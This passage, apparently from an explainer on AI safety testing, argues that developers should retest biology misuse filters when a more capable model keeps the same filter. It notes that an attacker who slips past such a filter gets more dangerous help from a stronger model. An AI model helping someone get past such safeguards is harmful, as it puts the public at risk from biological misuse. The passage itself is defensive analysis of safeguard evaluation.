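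The developer should also repeat the test when it changes the model but not the filter. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 even though it judged the model more capable in biology than the previous one. If the filter misses 1 dangerous question in 100 on both models, an attacker who gets through receives a better answer from the more capable one. To keep the risk the same, the developer would have to make the filter miss less often or compensate with other safeguards.
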